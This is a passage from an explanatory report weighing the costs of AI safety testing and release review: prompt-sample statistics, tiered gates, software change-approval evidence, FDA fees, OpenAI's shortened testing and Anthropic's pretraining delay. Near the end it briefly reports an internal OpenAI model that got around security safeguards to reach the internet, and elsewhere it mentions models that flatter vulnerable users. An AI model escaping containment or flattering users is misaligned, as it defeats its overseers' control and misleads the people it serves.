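The prompts must also be independent, and in practice many are variations of one another. Suppose a company writes 300 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times. If the correlation between results within a scenario is 0.5, the 30,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 600 independent ones, enough to rule out a failure rate of roughly 1 in 200.

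Developers seldom publish what they spend on evaluations. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 test runs of AI agents in areas such as coding and customer service, or $1.84 a run. At that price, 53 million runs a year would cost about $97 million. Short questions with automatic marking are much cheaper. At an assumed one cent each, 53 million would cost about $530,000. A company can therefore afford to check thousands of refusals for every checkpoint, but probably not thousands of long agent tasks, where many of the newer risks lie.

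### Tiered gates

A tiered gate gives every update a cheap automatic test and saves the expensive work for fixed intervals or triggers. For the five-hour cycle, it might look like this:

- **Every checkpoint:** 900 automatic prompts, which rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 300.
- **Every week:** the full set of 30,000 prompts.
- **Every month, or when a trigger goes off:** people examine the model, read a sample of conversations and reconsider the tests.

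This takes about 3.1 million prompts a year, 6% of the original number. If an update introduces a fault that affects 1 request in 1,000, a single short test of 900 prompts has a 59% chance of finding it, and three in a row have a 93% chance. Each test needs new prompts, because rerunning the same 900 would mostly repeat the same answers.

Tiered gates can miss faults that the automatic tests do not measure. If a new fault is equally likely to appear on any day, users will have it for an average of 15 days, or about 72 versions, before the next monthly review. A trigger shortens the wait only if somebody has foreseen the problem well enough to measure it. Someone also has to decide which changes a person should review. At Meta, that decision initially depended on product teams' own answers to a questionnaire.

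### What software teams' experience shows

Software companies argued about release reviews long before they had AI models to update. Many require a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team, to approve important changes. DORA, a Google research group, surveys technology workers every year about their teams' practices and results. According to DORA's *streamlining change approval*, the 2019 survey found that approval by outsiders slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it reduced the share of changes that failed. Slow approval also led teams to release larger batches of changes less often, which was associated with more failures. sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness* quotes a similar result from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim.

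DORA recommends peer review and automated testing of changes, with extra scrutiny for high-risk ones. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake.

The surveys are limited because they rely on people's descriptions of their own teams, and because a correlation cannot establish that the boards made no difference. Fragile systems, for example, may cause many failures at a bank and also lead it to set up a strict board.

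*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, used firms' records to analyse more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some boards rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

Major changes are harder, so they might have failed even more often without the boards. Teams may also fix or withdraw weak proposals before a board sees them. Still, a board that never refuses anything is probably not catching much. The FCA, like DORA, found that smaller, more frequent releases went better. It also found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year, which supports experienced oversight as well.

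Both sources mostly measure failures that somebody notices, such as an outage, so they are good evidence for automating the search for broken software. They are much weaker evidence against outside review of an AI model's ethics, because a team may not notice that its model flatters vulnerable users, or may have a commercial reason not to look.

AI has since increased the number of changes to review. DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people found that AI helped teams deliver more software, often at the expense of stability, according to Harvey's *DORA 2025* (2025). TechTarget's *Google DORA* notes that AI no longer slowed delivery, as it had in the previous year's survey, but that the stability problem remained. A May 2026 DORA report found that productivity dips for one to three months before it rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Doubling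 the number of changes effectively halves the attention each one gets unless a company reviews its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks. Spotify reviewed all three after AI-assisted work more than doubled its monthly code changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

### The price of an FDA application

For medical devices, the cost of outside approval is partly public. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA charged $26,067 for a standard 510(k) application and $6,517 for one from a small business. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. Including that time, its target is an average of 112 days.

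A maker that needed a new application for every quarterly update would pay about $104,000 a year in fees. The wait would be a bigger problem, because four applications in a row would take 448 days. An authorised change control plan removes the fee and the wait for each planned update, but the maker still has to gather evidence. For Fibresolve, where a diagnosis took a median of 213 days, gathering evidence could take longer than the FDA's review.

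### Shortened testing at OpenAI

Companies that set their own deadlines can save time by testing less. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for serious risks. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some o3 testers had less than a week with the reasoning model, which was then close to release. Former staff also criticised the company for testing earlier checkpoints instead of the version it released.

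OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the checkpoints were practically identical to the released models. Automation plausibly explains part of the saving, since software can run a fixed set of prompts in hours. It does less to speed up the search for dangers that nobody has written a test for. When o3 came out a few days later, METR said it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time.

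The EU's Code of Practice now treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, so a test of less than a week would be too short. OpenAI has also accepted much longer interruptions. In 2026, it took more than three weeks to confirm that Astra had Critical hacking abilities after saying that it might. But developers don't have to publish how long testers had with each model, so outsiders can't tell whether testing before an ordinary release has become longer or shorter. Longer tests before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during a test.

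### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, a stage that comes well before release. The delay was to last at least six weeks, until January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Dario Amodei calls this delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic may extend the delay if the improvements are not good enough by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

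Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research into making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low.

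The pause in pretraining has a small effect because most of the work continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better training methods to use when pretraining starts in January, and the company can keep improving its existing models through post-training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how unused improvements in algorithms build up during a pause and let a company catch up quickly afterwards. The paper also suggests that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers. If the pause slowed progress by only 5% to 7% for 42 days, the loss would be two to three days.

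A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. The table gives estimates of how long such a rule would delay three milestones.

| Wait before each new model helps with research | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

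The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They point out that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their results don't independently confirm the AI Futures Project's estimates because they used the group's own model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide, and the 60-to-90-day estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

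These figures also measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives no later. Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gives up by delaying, though. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

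A fixed wait can also affect how developers test. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum test period for each checkpoint of a significantly more capable model, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. During that time, the developer could continue training the checkpoint but could use it internally only for safety testing. If the rule also stopped training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

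### How competition changes the sum

In the earlier example, a ten-day review of the slow product cost $190,000 in delay. Suppose customers start moving to a rival during those ten days, so each day costs $60,000 instead of $20,000. The delay then costs $570,000, and the review is no longer worth its cost. If every company had to wait ten days, customers would have less reason to move, and the same review would be worth its cost again. Each company may therefore prefer a rule that binds everybody but refuse to follow it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI developers in this position.

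Competition can make waiting less useful as well as more expensive. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model on schedule, one company's delay prevents less harm. Amodei offers a partial answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a company with good practices attracts staff and customers, which pushes its rivals to adopt the same practices. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

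The six-week delay may have set Anthropic back less than it appears. If the company leads by three months and its research slowed by only two or three days, as forecast, its research lead is nearly intact rather than cut in half. The main commercial loss is then that its next model may go on sale later. By the same forecast, the delay looks weak as a safety measure.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had joined the stock market earlier that month, and its shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement. But one morning's trading is poor evidence, and Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. OpenAI had also lost time, having delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

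A company can limit its losses from a pause by making the pause conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. The company would then lose at most the time spent on the trial pause. Irving admits that deciding whether to resume would be hard, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were slowing down.

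A law could settle that question for the companies it covers. Lifland doubts American rules alone would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.
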